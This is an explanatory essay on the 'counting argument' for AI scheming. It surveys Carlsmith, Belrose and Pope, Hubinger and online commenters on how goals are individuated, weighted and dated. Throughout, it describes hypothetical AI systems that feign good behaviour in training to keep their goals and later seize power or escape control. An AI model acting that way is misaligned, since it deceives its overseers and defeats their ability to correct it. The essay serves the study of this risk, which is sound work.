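# How to tell AI goals apart when counting them

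## The counting argument and what it takes to count goals

In AI safety, a counting argument is an inference from how many possible systems have some property to how likely training is to produce one of them. The best-known one concerns deception. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs, until its behaviour earns a high score. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts the weights based on the score, and two systems with quite different goals can earn the same score. One might do well because it wants what its developers reward, while another might want something unrelated and do well because a high score keeps its goal intact until it can act on it. Talk of what a system "wants" is standard in this literature, though people disagree about how literally to take it.

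Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the version of the argument that critics have since answered. According to the argument, many more possible goals lead a system to do well for ulterior reasons than lead it to do well sincerely. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that a system sophisticated enough to pretend would do well for ulterior reasons if trained with ordinary methods. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that future systems will spontaneously start to scheme at perhaps 0.1% or less. The two estimates assume different conditions, but much of the gap comes from a disagreement about whether counting goals in this way is valid at all.

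### The argument, premise by premise

The argument depends on three of Carlsmith's terms. An episode is the period over which training directly pressures a system to care about results, so a system that ignored everything after the episode would do no worse in training. If developers reward a system for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, and nothing later affects how they adjust its weights, the episode lasts ten minutes. A training saint is a system that wants what training rewards, in this case gold coins collected during the episode. A schemer understands how it is trained and deliberately does well in training to gain power, for itself or for other AIs, in pursuit of a goal that extends beyond the episode.

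Systems can also do well without being either. One might have learned to want gold things in general, because coins were the only gold things around in training. Another might want the reward itself and care about nothing past the end of the episode. With these in place, the argument runs:

1. Non-schemers that do well in training need fairly specific goals: gold coins on the episode, or something that tracks gold coins very closely, or reward on the episode.
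2. Schemers can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode. Carlsmith's examples are paperclips over all time, staples over all time and happiness over all time.
3. In this sense there are "more" schemers that do well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

The quotation marks around "more" are Carlsmith's own, and most of the difficulty sits inside them.

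Premise 2 also holds only if doing well in training is a good way to get power later. The usual story is that training changes a system that scores badly, possibly including its goal, and mostly leaves a high-scoring system unchanged. A system that wants paperclips in the long run would then have a reason to collect coins now. Carlsmith is not sure this is right, since training may keep changing a system's goals even if it behaves well. If the story is wrong, the wide variety of goals in premise 2 no longer leads to good behaviour in training, and the argument has no such variety to count.

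If we grant the condition, the argument is better than some similar ones. "Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, so nobody will ever build a car" is a bad argument because it leaves out the builder. Carlsmith's count partly accounts for training, which plays the builder's role, by excluding every system that scores badly and comparing only the rest.

### The strict version and the hazy one

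Carlsmith calls the direct step from premise 3 to premise 4 the strict counting argument, and does not endorse it. The step relies on something like the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. Applied here, the principle could mean either that SGD is equally likely to produce any of the high-scoring systems, or that it is more likely to produce some than others, but nobody knows which, and equal probabilities are the right way to express that ignorance.

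Neither reading satisfies Carlsmith, because schemers and non-schemers differ as classes in ways that may affect which one SGD selects. Suppose Bob went out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he prefers Mexican food, the ten-to-one ratio is little help in working out where he went. The size of a ratio can mislead too. Carlsmith imagines 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal and supposes that one step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals still in play. A hundred steps would then cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. The ratio is invented, and the steps help only if something in training favours non-schemers. If the two kinds of system score the same, the score won't separate them, however long the run. Carlsmith's main candidate for such a pressure is the extra reasoning a schemer has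 to do, which takes time and computing power.

Carlsmith is persuaded by the hazy counting argument, which does not use a uniform distribution. It holds that there seem to be "lots of ways" a system could end up a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong extra story about why training will avoid it. The number of goals still matters. A system might in principle do well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith would not give that possibility similar weight, because it is a single odd goal, whereas many goals could lead to scheming. He describes the hazy argument as "unprincipled and informal" and wonders whether it moves him mainly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

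Belrose and Pope reply that the hazy argument is the strict one in softer words, since it still spreads belief over an ill-defined set of "ways". The contrast with the raises partly supports them. Wanting a raise for one particular engineer, for another engineer, or for the whole night shift are all ways of wanting raises for staff, and one could list thousands. Whether these count as a single odd goal or a large family of goals depends on how finely one divides goals, and neither the hazy argument nor the strict one includes a rule for that.

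### Five rules for when two goals are one

To claim that there are more of one thing than another, one needs a unit for counting them. Carlsmith does not supply one. The strict counting argument, as he reconstructs it, takes "whatever method of counting" gives schemers the majority. But someone could then inflate the number of schemers by listing "paperclips" and "bent-wire fasteners for paper" as separate goals. A sameness rule, a rule for when two differently described goals count as one, would prevent this. There are at least five candidates for such a rule.

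Suppose three systems differ only in their goals, and training rewards them for collecting gold coins on the episode. The first wants as many paperclips as possible over all time, the second wants as many staples as possible over all time, and the third, a training saint, wants gold coins on the episode. The first two are schemers, and all three collect coins equally well.

| Rule | Two goals are one when the systems that have them… | Goals among the three systems | Schemer goals to others |
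|---|---|---|---|
| Training behaviour | behave alike on everything in training | 1 | no division |
| Reachable behaviour | behave alike in every situation they can in fact reach | 1, 2 or 3 | none, 1 to 1, or 2 to 1 |
| Possible behaviour | behave alike in every possible situation | 3 | 2 to 1 |
| Representation | hold the same goal in the same internal form | 3, or no answer | 2 to 1, or no answer |
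| Program | run the same program, or have the same weights | as many as there are programs or weight settings | unknown |

The counting argument fails under the training-behaviour rule. The three goals are training-equivalent, meaning that they produce the same behaviour on everything in training, so they count as one goal. Premise 3 depends on distinguishing schemers from saints, which this rule does not allow.

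Under the reachable-behaviour rule, the number of goals depends on how well developers control their systems. If the systems never get a chance to seize power, all three collect coins for ever and there is one goal. If they can attempt an escape that always fails at the first step, the paperclip and staple systems make the same attempt while the saint goes on collecting coins, so there are two goals. The paperclip and staple systems count as having different goals only if an escape can succeed, because then one fills the world with paperclips and the other with staples. A company could therefore reduce the number of schemer goals by improving its security, without changing the systems' weights. That sounds absurd as a fact about minds, but it fits a practical concern that Carlsmith shares. He asks whether AIs will seek power in harmful ways on the inputs they will actually receive, and notes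 that even schemers could avoid doing so under tight enough control. Belrose and Pope go further and hold that systems which behave well in every scenario they are likely to meet are aimed at the right things in every practical sense. A comment on their essay objected that training secures good behaviour only in the situations it contains. The training-behaviour rule considers only those situations, while the reachable-behaviour rule also considers others that the systems could meet.

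If we tell goals apart by possible behaviour, the three goals are distinct whether or not anybody ever leaves a door open, and the count is two schemer goals to one. Belrose and Pope endorse a principle of this kind in a footnote. They say that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in what the agent would do in some possible scenario, and that a change with no such effect would have no practical consequences. One difficulty is that behaviour depends on beliefs and abilities as well as goals, so we have to hold those fixed in every comparison. Another is that the set of possible situations has no obvious limit.

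The representation rule counts goals by how systems represent them internally. Carlsmith describes a "clean" picture in which a system has a goal slot, a separate part that holds its goal and could be refilled without changing the rest. If the three systems are built like that, we can read their slots and find three goals. A stricter reading of "same form" would also separate goals that never produce different behaviour. For example, one saint might store "gold coin" as a single concept and another as "gold" and "coin" together, yet they could act alike everywhere. In the "messy" picture, a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb produces the system's goal-directed behaviour. There may then be no slot to read, in which case the rule gives no count.

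The messy picture also casts doubt on the assumption that all three systems collect coins equally well. Carlsmith compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm, an animal-rights advocate who plans to donate his wages to animal charities and a man who loves the work. The advocate will probably do the job worse because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. If goals and abilities mix this way in AI systems, some schemers would fail the entrance test in premise 3.

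The program rule draws the finest distinctions of the five. Many programs can produce the same behaviour, and many weight settings can produce the same program. Under this rule, each of the three systems counts many times, and the ratio of schemers to saints is the ratio of those counts. Nobody has measured the counts for a system capable of scheming.

People tend to choose among these rules according to their view of what a goal is. Belrose and Pope call the two main views goal realism, which holds that a system's goals are real inner causes that explain its behaviour, and goal reductionism, which holds that talk of goals only sorts and summarises patterns of behaviour. Realism fits naturally with the representation rule, and reductionism with the behavioural rules. Belrose and Pope also cite the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would allow indifference only over whatever is most basic in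 the order of explanation. A goal realist could use this restriction to spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. Belrose and Pope accept neither the restriction nor goal realism.

Goals are still hard to tell apart by looking at behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind behavioural and mechanistic ways of detecting goals. It reports that one published behavioural measure of goal-directedness gives unintuitive results in some odd cases and cannot be computed in others.

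### Why an infinite set of goals needs a measure

The possible-behaviour rule gave a ratio of two to one only because the example had three systems in it. Wanting paperclips of at least one gram, at least two grams, at least three grams and so on are all different goals under the rule, because systems with these goals would behave differently in some possible situation. A schemer could have any of them, so the list of possible schemers is endless. The list of non-schemers is endless too, since a system could want gold coins on the episode plus gold thimbles, gold combs or any other gold object that never turned up in training.

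Counting can't show whether schemer goals outnumber other goals if both lists are endless, because the two lists can be paired off item by item with none left over. Taking a long sample and looking at the proportion doesn't help either, because the proportion depends on the order in which we list the goals. If we keep listing two schemer goals and then one other goal, the schemers' share settles at two thirds. If we keep listing one schemer goal and then two others, it settles at one third. Both procedures eventually reach every goal on both lists.

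What one needs in place of a count is a measure, an assignment of weights to sets of possibilities, with a total of 1 if the weights are to serve as probabilities. The principle of indifference cannot supply it for an endless list. Give every goal the same positive weight, however tiny, and the total passes 1; give every goal zero and the total is zero. Some goals must weigh more than others, and somebody has to decide which. (Over a continuous range, say a minimum weight between one and two grams, an even spread does exist, but an even spread over the weight is not an even spread over its square, so different ways of dividing the possibilities still give different probabilities.)

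Carlsmith concedes the point in a footnote. He writes that the space of possible goals "isn't very well-defined" and seems infinite in a way that calls for a measure, so he uses "count" only loosely. He adds that a real computer can hold only finitely many weight settings for a given network, which would allow a literal count if one were needed. This is correct, since a network with a trillion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 trillion settings. But this would be a count of weight settings rather than goals. To count goals, one has to sort the settings into those that amount to wanting paperclips, those that amount to wanting staples and so on, which again requires a rule for when two goals are the same.

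Counting settings also raises the question of whether to give each one equal weight. In the discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), an online essay, a commenter proposed running an enormous network through every setting of its weights at a fixed precision and seeing how few of the superintelligent ones are friendly. The essay's author thought this a more reasonable starting point than most, but pointed out that of all the DNA sequences that would make an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, and yet evolution produces legs readily. The parallel is good as far as it goes, since a finite set fixes the total but not how the selection process moves through it. Both agreed that a count is some evidence, and the author added that it should move people less the further it is from how developers actually train systems.

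### Weighing goals by their length

A popular way to choose the weights is by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a given language. Shorter descriptions get more weight. Another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay showed how this weighting can come from counting, though it can look like an alternative to it. Suppose a system's memory holds N bits and a program takes up k of them. The other N − k bits can be anything, so 2<sup>N−k</sup> settings of the memory contain that program, and twice as many contain a program one bit shorter.

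Applying this to the three systems can reverse the earlier result. Suppose, with invented figures, that each goal takes 20 bits to write down and that a schemer needs 3 more bits to work out when to play along and when to stop. Each schemer then has an eighth as many settings as the saint, so the two schemers together have a quarter as many. The possible-behaviour rule favoured schemers two to one, but this count favours the saint four to one. Schemers would be ahead again if there were more than eight schemer goals of the same length. Fewer would be needed if some were shorter than the saint's goal, which Carlsmith thinks likely in some sense because a schemer can have whatever goal is easiest to write. He also thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs this advantage.

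All these lengths depend on the language used for the descriptions. Computer scientists often ignore this because translating from one general-purpose programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the program. Carlsmith points out that it is unclear when a fixed number is small enough to ignore, and 3 bits determined the result in the example above. Belrose and Pope argue that short descriptions pick out likely goals only in a language that already gives short codes to likely things, and that "simple" then just means "likely" and cannot explain why a goal is likely. A language with one short word for paperclips and a long phrase for whatever the developers rewarded would favour the paperclip system before training began.

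## The list of goals in the original argument

Carlsmith compares a long list of goals that could lead to scheming, from paperclips to happiness, with a short list of other goals that would lead a model to score well. The wording of the goals affects both lists.

The goals on the long list all have the form "as much X as possible over all time". With almost any X that power would help to get, such a goal could lead a system to scheme. The short list can't be generated this way. A system that wants paperclips on the episode, and cares about nothing afterwards, has no reason to collect coins, so it scores badly and drops out. This difference between the lists is real however one phrases the goals, but the number of entries on each list depends on the phrasing. Paperclips and staples are separate entries on the long list, while "anything that tracks gold coins very closely" is a single entry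 on the short list that covers a whole family of goals.

It is also unclear which goals belong on the short list. Belrose and Pope, in summarising the argument, write that a non-schemer's motives must be benign by definition. Carlsmith's list is wider. He notes that non-schemers don't necessarily want what their developers want, and his list includes a system that cares only about its reward on the episode, which few people would call benign. Putting only benign goals on the short list makes the ratio larger, but the ratio then compares schemers with benign systems and leaves out the systems that are neither.

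Carlsmith also quotes a version of the argument from Mark Xu that counts everything a system works towards, including the means to its final goal. A powerful system will work towards many things, most of which are means to its final goal. Xu takes this to suggest that, for any given objective, most systems that work towards it do so as a means to something else. This follows only if final goals differ widely from one system to the next. Suppose ten people love chess for its own sake, and all of them work for money, a quiet flat and a good night's sleep so that they can play. Most of what each person pursues is a means, but none of them pursues chess as a means.

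### One Christ and a huge number of Pascals

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave the starkest version of the two lists in a talk, published as the edited transcript *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He uses an analogy, which he credits to Buck Shlegeris, about a God who wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal doesn't much care about the Bible and would rather be doing mathematics, but he follows it exactly to stay out of hell. In AI terms, Christ is a system whose own goal matches what training rewards, much like a training saint. Luther is a system that looks up what its developers want and does that, and Pascal is a schemer.

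Hubinger then counts them. There is "essentially only one" Christ, since there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are several Luthers, because a Luther can point to different Bibles, and he counts even two copies of the same text separately. There are "a huge number of Pascals", because a Pascal can care about anything at all. He concludes that training probably has to specify fewer bits to produce a Pascal than to produce a Christ or a Luther.

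The problem is that the original argument uses a different rule for each of Christ, Luther and Pascal to decide when two goals are the same. Two Luthers with identical Bibles want the same text followed, and they would differ only if somebody altered one of the copies. A rule strict enough to separate them might also separate two Christs who want the same things but store them in different parts of memory. A looser rule that merged the Luthers by their reason for following the Bible would also merge the Pascals, since they all follow it to stay out of hell, and there would then be one of each.

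Charlie Steiner, commenting on the transcript, questioned whether there is only one Christ. He wanted an AI that could handle situations he would struggle to understand, which a copy of him couldn't do. Hubinger agreed that he had perhaps put it too strongly, and said he meant a system with the same objective but possibly much better knowledge and planning. He still thought there was approximately one such system. Steiner answered that there are several ways to extrapolate what a person wants, though he agreed that they leave far less variety than scheming does. So both expected schemers to be more numerous. Hubinger has since said that he counts parameterizations (settings of the weights) rather than goals.

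### Dividing the saint as finely as the schemers

Wanting gold coins on the episode can mean many different goals, depending on what counts as a coin. A gold medal, a commemorative token, or a coin hammered flat might or might not count. If none of these appears in training, a system can include or exclude each one and get the same score. Twenty such open yes-or-no questions give 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, versions of the goal, and systems with different versions would behave differently in some possible situation. Carlsmith would classify some of these systems as having learned slightly the wrong goal, rather than as saints, but they all belong on his short list.

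Suppose there are a million schemer goals of the form "as much X as possible over all time". The table gives the ratio for several ways of dividing the two lists.

| Open questions about each schemer goal | Open questions about the coin goal | Schemer goals | Coin goals | Schemer goals for each coin goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 million | 1 | 1 million |
| 0 | 20 | 1 million | 1.05 million | 0.95 |
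| 20 | 20 | 1.05 trillion | 1.05 million | 1 million |
| 20 | 40 | 1.05 trillion | 1.10 trillion | 0.95 |

Dividing only the coin goal flips the ratio, but this is unfair, because paperclips also have borderline cases, such as plastic or bent ones. If we ask twenty questions of every goal on both lists, the ratio returns to a million to one. It flips again if there are about twenty more open questions about what training rewards than about the average schemer goal. This is plausible if developers reward honesty instead of coins. Two ideas of honesty might differ on rounding a number, keeping quiet about a surprise party or flattering a nervous beginner. Carlsmith considers a system that ends up with an "off-kilter" concept of honesty.

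Hubinger argues that a more complicated training objective favours schemers because, unlike a Pascal, a Christ has to match every detail of it. In this count, the details that training leaves open have the opposite effect, because each one doubles the number of goals on the short list.

The long list has a good defence, however. Developers can add medals and tokens to the training environment. Each question they settle this way halves the number of coin goals that still score well but leaves the number of schemer goals unchanged, because a schemer collects the right coins whatever it thinks a paperclip is. Hubinger assumes what he calls the limit of adversarial training, in which developers have added so many awkward cases that only a system that fully understands what they want can do well. No questions about the coin remain open in this limit, so there is one coin goal and over a trillion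 schemer goals. His single Christ therefore depends on a very thorough training process. Developers who reward something as broad as honesty will probably leave far more than twenty questions open about it, but nobody knows how many they would leave open about the average schemer goal.

### Restaurants close to home

The ratio may matter in a different way if SGD changes a system's goal little by little. By the time a system understands that it is in training, it probably already has a goal that scores fairly well. Carlsmith asks which of the highest-scoring goals is nearest, meaning the one SGD can reach with the least change. By analogy, Bob might have ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of his house. If they are scattered independently, and no Chinese restaurant is likelier to be close than any Mexican one, the probability that the closest is Chinese is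 100 in 110, or about 91%. This argument doesn't assume that SGD chooses evenly among goals.

In a footnote, Carlsmith adds that the point is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in the same neighbourhood. In the extreme case, all hundred are on one short street, located at random like each of the ten Mexican restaurants. The street is then effectively a single location, so the probability that the closest restaurant is Chinese falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%, even though the number of restaurants hasn't changed.

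There is some reason to think schemer goals cluster like this. If a system starts out caring only about the episode, every schemer goal requires SGD to extend its concern past the episode, whether the goal involves paperclips or staples. A non-schemer goal that takes less change to reach than this extension requires would be nearer than any schemer goal. Hubinger thinks the extension is a short, simple change. One commenter doubted this, since a system first needs the ability to plan over the long term. Carlsmith adds that SGD moves in tiny steps that each have to improve the score, and it isn't clear that a system halfway to being a schemer would score any better.

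The restaurant example also shows that if we count kinds instead of individuals, the result depends on how we divide the kinds. If we have no idea what food Bob likes, Carlsmith finds it tempting to spread our belief more evenly over cuisines than over restaurants. With two cuisines, an even spread lowers the probability of Chinese food from 91% to 50%. If a guidebook lists Cantonese, Sichuan, Hunanese and Shandong cooking separately, the probability rises to 80%. The same goes for AI systems. Carlsmith has four classes that score well (saints, systems with a slightly wrong goal, reward seekers and schemers), so an even spread would give schemers 25%, or 50% if we merged all the non-schemers into one class. Carlsmith's own estimate is also about 25%, but he doesn't reach it this way.

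### Ratios in bits

Carlsmith imagines 2<sup>100</sup> schemer goals for every other goal, a ratio of about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to one. The ratio is easier to judge in bits, where each bit is a factor of two, so the schemers lead by 100 bits. Hubinger also uses bits when he describes alignment researchers as "some number of bits underwater". He thinks a modest technique might be enough for 10 bits, while 10,000 might require developers to completely change how they train systems, and he doesn't know which figure is closer. When a commenter asked how much doubling or quadrupling the pressure against deception would help, Hubinger answered that this is only one or two bits, and that a gap that small in either direction would surprise him.

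Suppose schemers' extra reasoning puts them at a 0.007% disadvantage at each step of training, and these disadvantages multiply. After a million steps they come to about 101 bits, enough to cancel the schemers' 100-bit lead. So a disadvantage too small to notice might cancel a ratio that seems impossible to overcome. But the 0.007% is as invented as the ratio, and it offsets the 100 bits only because it applies to schemers alone.

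The effect of choosing one sameness rule over another can also be measured in bits. Splitting the coin goal according to twenty open questions, without splitting the schemer goals, reduced the schemers' lead by 20 bits.

Carlsmith gives another calculation that could set an upper limit on the lead. Suppose a system has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about a quadrillion, and that having a goal means having a pointer to one of them, in effect an instruction to pursue that concept. Fifty bits are enough to give every concept its own address. He infers that pointing to a typical non-schemer goal instead of the simplest schemer goal takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion. If goals are single concepts, the long list also has at most 2<sup>50</sup> entries, which is 50 bits. Goals that combine several concepts would exceed this limit, and counting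 them would require a rule for which combinations to allow.

### Goals that drift

The researcher Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith a problem with the schemers' side of the count. A system that schemes for staples collects coins exactly as one that schemes for paperclips does. Once a system is scheming, its score no longer depends on its long-term goal, so SGD could change that goal from paperclips to staples without affecting training. Other pressures, such as a penalty on large weights, might change the goal.

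If the paperclip system foresees this, it loses its reason to collect coins, because the benefit will go to staples. But the staple system would reason the same way and stop collecting coins, so it would score badly and SGD wouldn't create it. The paperclip system's goal would then be safe, so it could scheme after all, but so could the staple system, and the problem returns. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle this loop. He guesses that if SGD would change paperclips into staples, a system that knew this wouldn't scheme, unless the different schemers found some elaborate way to cooperate.

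Much depends on how different the schemer considers the two goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a system whose goal is to make paperclips, which training changes into one whose goal is to make blue paperclips. The new system would have to use some resources on blue paint, but the original would much rather give power to it than to an agent with unrelated goals. The original could tolerate a lot of this kind of drift.

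This is a problem for the long list. If a schemer that wants paperclips would settle for staples, drift from one to the other won't deter it from scheming, but then it is odd to count them as two goals. If it regards them as quite different, they count as two, but neither gives it much reason to scheme as long as SGD can swap them. Some schemers could avoid the problem, such as those that want AIs in general to have power, whatever those AIs do with it. But that goal is much more specific than "almost anything", and Carlsmith accepts that stories relying on such goals weaken the argument from variety.

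Drift could also help the counting argument. If a system's weights wandered at random among settings that score equally well, with no push in any direction, they would eventually be as likely to be at one setting as at another, so schemers would be more likely if they had more settings. For this to work, the argument would have to count weight settings, and training would have to last long enough for the weights to wander between schemers and non-schemers. Carlsmith thinks SGD could turn one schemer into another especially easily.

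### Bertrand's chord

An old probability puzzle, named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, shows how much can depend on the way one divides the possibilities. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the same circle.

- Pick two random points on the circumference and join them. Put a corner of the triangle at the first point. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point lands on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circumference. The probability is 1/3.
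- Pick a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than half-way out from the centre. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

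Each method gives equal probability to equal possibilities, and they differ only in whether they divide endpoints, distances or midpoints equally. We could choose between them if we knew how somebody actually draws the chord, but the word "random" doesn't specify this.

The writer who made the comparison with DNA and legs applied the puzzle to AI goals in an online essay from May 2026. He argued that people who count goals spread their belief evenly over one feature of a future system, as one might over the midpoints of chords, and that a different feature would give a different answer. He compared the choice of feature to the choice of a map projection, since Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map. Belrose made a similar complaint in an online comment, asking how anyone had established a measure on the space of minds that "isn't totally arbitrary". Huemer's proposal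 to apply indifference only to whatever is most basic would settle which method to use if people could agree on what is most basic in a network.

One commenter on the 2026 essay replied that the choice of division hardly matters for AI, because almost any way of dividing the possibilities leaves friendly goals a tiny share unless someone builds a lot of very specific information into it. For example, if a system's goal were chosen by picking random strings of bits, with more weight on the shorter ones, he would bet at 999,999 to 1 that the system wouldn't want to spend its time building anime cat-girls. The essay's author agreed with the gist of this but doubted that there was one privileged way to encode goals as strings. He called the commenter's general claim a counting argument about counting arguments, and said it would be better to study the real set of possibilities directly. He added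 that sorting complicated networks by whether their goals are friendly already projects them onto something simpler, which could badly distort the proportions.

We can test the reply on the chord by asking for a much narrower result than before, that the chord passes within a hundredth of the radius from the centre. The probability is about 0.6% if we choose endpoints at random, 1% if we choose a distance along a radius, and 0.01% if we choose midpoints. Although these differ by up to a factor of a hundred, all are small, so the commenter has a point that a narrow target can be small under several natural divisions. But someone who has no idea of the scale of the distance might choose it evenly on a logarithmic scale, from a millionth of the radius up to the whole radius, and the probability would then be two thirds. This method uses no specific information about chords near the centre. To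 show that "almost any" division still makes the target small, we would need a way to weigh the divisions themselves.

The exception for very specific information matters more in practice, because training puts a lot of it into a network. The commenter allows for this in his figures, which he made up for illustration. He started with a chance of 1 in 10<sup>9999</sup> that a random superintelligent network is friendly, then raised it to around 20% for a network that had already learned from a large body of data, and to perhaps 50% after further training by its developers. Nearly all of this increase comes from facts about training, so his final figure would hardly differ if he had started from 1 in 10<sup>99</sup>.

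The reply also concerns friendly goals, whereas the counting argument compares schemers with other systems that score well. Suppose that, under some way of dividing up the possibilities, friendly systems that score well make up a trillionth of them. If schemers that score well make up a thousandth, they outnumber the friendly systems by a billion to one. But a schemer has to meet several conditions at once, and if the systems that do so make up only a quadrillionth of the possibilities, the friendly systems, with the same share as before, outnumber them by a thousand to one.

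## Goals with a date in them

The schemers in Carlsmith's examples want paperclips or staples over all time, while the training saint wants gold coins only until the episode ends. Many goals have time horizons between these two. A system might want gold coins until 1 January, until 2 January, or for the next six months. These goals are time-indexed, meaning their content includes a date or a time limit.

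If we count goals by possible behaviour, "coins until 1 January" and "coins until 2 January" are two goals. Suppose someone offers a system one coin now or three coins at noon on 2 January. A system that stops caring at the end of 1 January takes the one coin, and a system that cares for another day waits for the three. If nobody makes such an offer in training, the two goals are training-equivalent, and the training-behaviour rule counts them as one.

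Under the possible-behaviour rule, the number of goals depends on how finely we divide time. If we allow one cut-off per day for a year, there are 365 coin goals. One per hour gives 8,760, and one per minute gives 525,600. The possible systems are the same in each case. For example, a system that wants coins until noon on 1 January was always possible, but the daily list didn't include it.

The extra entries fall mostly on one side of the counting argument. A system that stops wanting coins halfway through an episode stops collecting them and scores badly, so goals that end during the episode drop out of the count. Nearly all the dated goals that score well therefore end after the episode does. Someone who counts a separate goal for each hour at which these could end, but counts "coins on the episode" as a single goal, can make the saint look as rare as they like.

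### Paying for the date

Weighting goals by description length can stop this. Picking one item from a list of N takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits, so a goal that includes one of N dates is log<sub>2</sub> N bits longer than the words "coins until" alone. Each extra bit halves a goal's probability, so each of the N dated goals gets 1/N of the family's probability, and the total is the same however large N is.

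| Cut-offs over one year | Goals in the family | Bits to name the cut-off | Each goal's share | Family total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 365 | 8.5 | 1/365 | 1 |
| Hourly | 8,760 | 13.1 | 1/8,760 | 1 |
| Every minute | 525,600 | 19.0 | 1/525,600 | 1 |

Specifying a goal's date to the hour instead of the day adds about 4.6 bits to every description and multiplies the number of descriptions by 24, and the two effects cancel exactly.

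The calculation assumes that training favours goals with short descriptions, and that the length of "coins until" determines the family's total probability. It also assumes that all dates have descriptions of the same length. Whether they do depends on the language, and in most languages "until 2030" is shorter than "until 5.43 p.m. on 9 March 2031". Unequal lengths would shift probability between dates within the family without changing its total.

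A more serious assumption is that the list of dates ends. The table stops after a year, but a goal about coins could have a later cut-off. If we spread the family's probability evenly over more years, a larger share goes to distant cut-offs. If the list never ends, we can't spread it evenly, and near dates have to get more probability than far ones.

One natural way to do this is to give a cut-off n days ahead a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. A date n days ahead then takes roughly 2 log<sub>2</sub> n bits to describe, because the description has to include the length of the number as well as the number itself. The cut-offs more than m days ahead have a total probability of 1/(m + 1).

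This affects the comparison between schemers and other systems. Suppose a system can't escape its developers' control for a year, so only cut-offs more than a year away give it a reason to scheme. Their share of the family varies widely:

| How we spread the family's probability | Share with cut-offs more than a year away |
|---|---|
| Evenly over every day of the next 100 years | 99% |
| Evenly over every day of the next 10 years | 90% |
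| 1/(n(n + 1)), counting in years | 50% |
| 1/(n(n + 1)), counting in days | 0.27% |
| 1/(n(n + 1)), counting in hours | 0.011% |

The family's total is the same in every row, so the remedy stops the choice of unit from affecting how much probability the dated goals get together. But in the last two rows, changing from days to hours makes the share of distant cut-offs about 24 times smaller, so the unit can still affect how much of that probability goes to potential schemers.

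### Leaving the date out

The same method gives a lot of probability to a goal with no date. Suppose every description of a coin goal includes one bit to mark whether a time limit follows. The undated goal then gets half the probability, and 365 dated goals share the other half, so the undated goal is 365 times as likely as any one of them. If leaving out the limit means "over all time", the undated goal is a potential schemer goal, and it is as likely as all the dated goals combined.

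Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect undated goals. Goals may not come with time limits by default, and making a system indifferent to everything after a certain point may take extra work. If developers train a system to solve mathematics problems in five minutes each, it might learn to want the problem solved, and that desire needn't end after five minutes. Adding "on this episode" to a goal also makes its description longer.

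A goal without a time limit, however, doesn't have to concern anything after the episode. Carlsmith's example is a system that wants its answer to a user to be honest and doesn't care about the answer's consequences. This goal mentions neither a date nor an episode, but nothing that happens later affects whether it is met. Similarly, a system whose goal is "pick up the coin in front of you" has no reason to plan an escape. The shortest description of a coin goal could be of this kind, and it isn't clear whether a network would learn this kind first or one that extends past the episode.

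*Scheming AIs* also considers whether a goal that ignores when things happen might be simpler than one that gives timing some particular importance. Carlsmith thinks this is a fairly weak reason to expect goals that cover all of time. Even developers who deliberately train systems to plan ahead may want a goal with a time limit, such as "optimize my profit in a year" rather than optimising profit for ever.

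A date also differs from a duration. Carlsmith gives the example of a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and ends on 1 July. A system in this run that wants coins until 1 March would collect them throughout February and then stop, so its score would collapse and SGD would change it. A system that wants coins for ten minutes from whenever it is acting would not have this problem. To score well for the whole run, a system with a calendar date in its goal needs a date near or after the end of the run, which is long after almost every episode. So "on this episode" is better thought of as a duration than as one entry on a list of dates. Specifying it requires a description of the duration, and the system can use the same description every day.

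### Ten minutes or a hundred clicks

A system may measure a duration in different units from its developers. Carlsmith suggests that it might track steps in a simulated world, the amount of text it has read and written, or the number of clicks it has used on a task. If every training episode allows 100 clicks and lasts ten minutes, "finish within 100 clicks" and "finish within ten minutes" lead to the same behaviour in training.

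The goals can cover different lengths of time later. If the system works for a user who responds once a week, and it can click only once after each response, 100 clicks take almost two years. A system with the clicks goal would care about events well over a year away, although its goal hasn't changed and its developers might describe it as short-term. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals that reach past the episode more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within some amount of calendar time. He also worries that his own emphasis on episodes makes them seem a more natural unit for a system's motives than they are.

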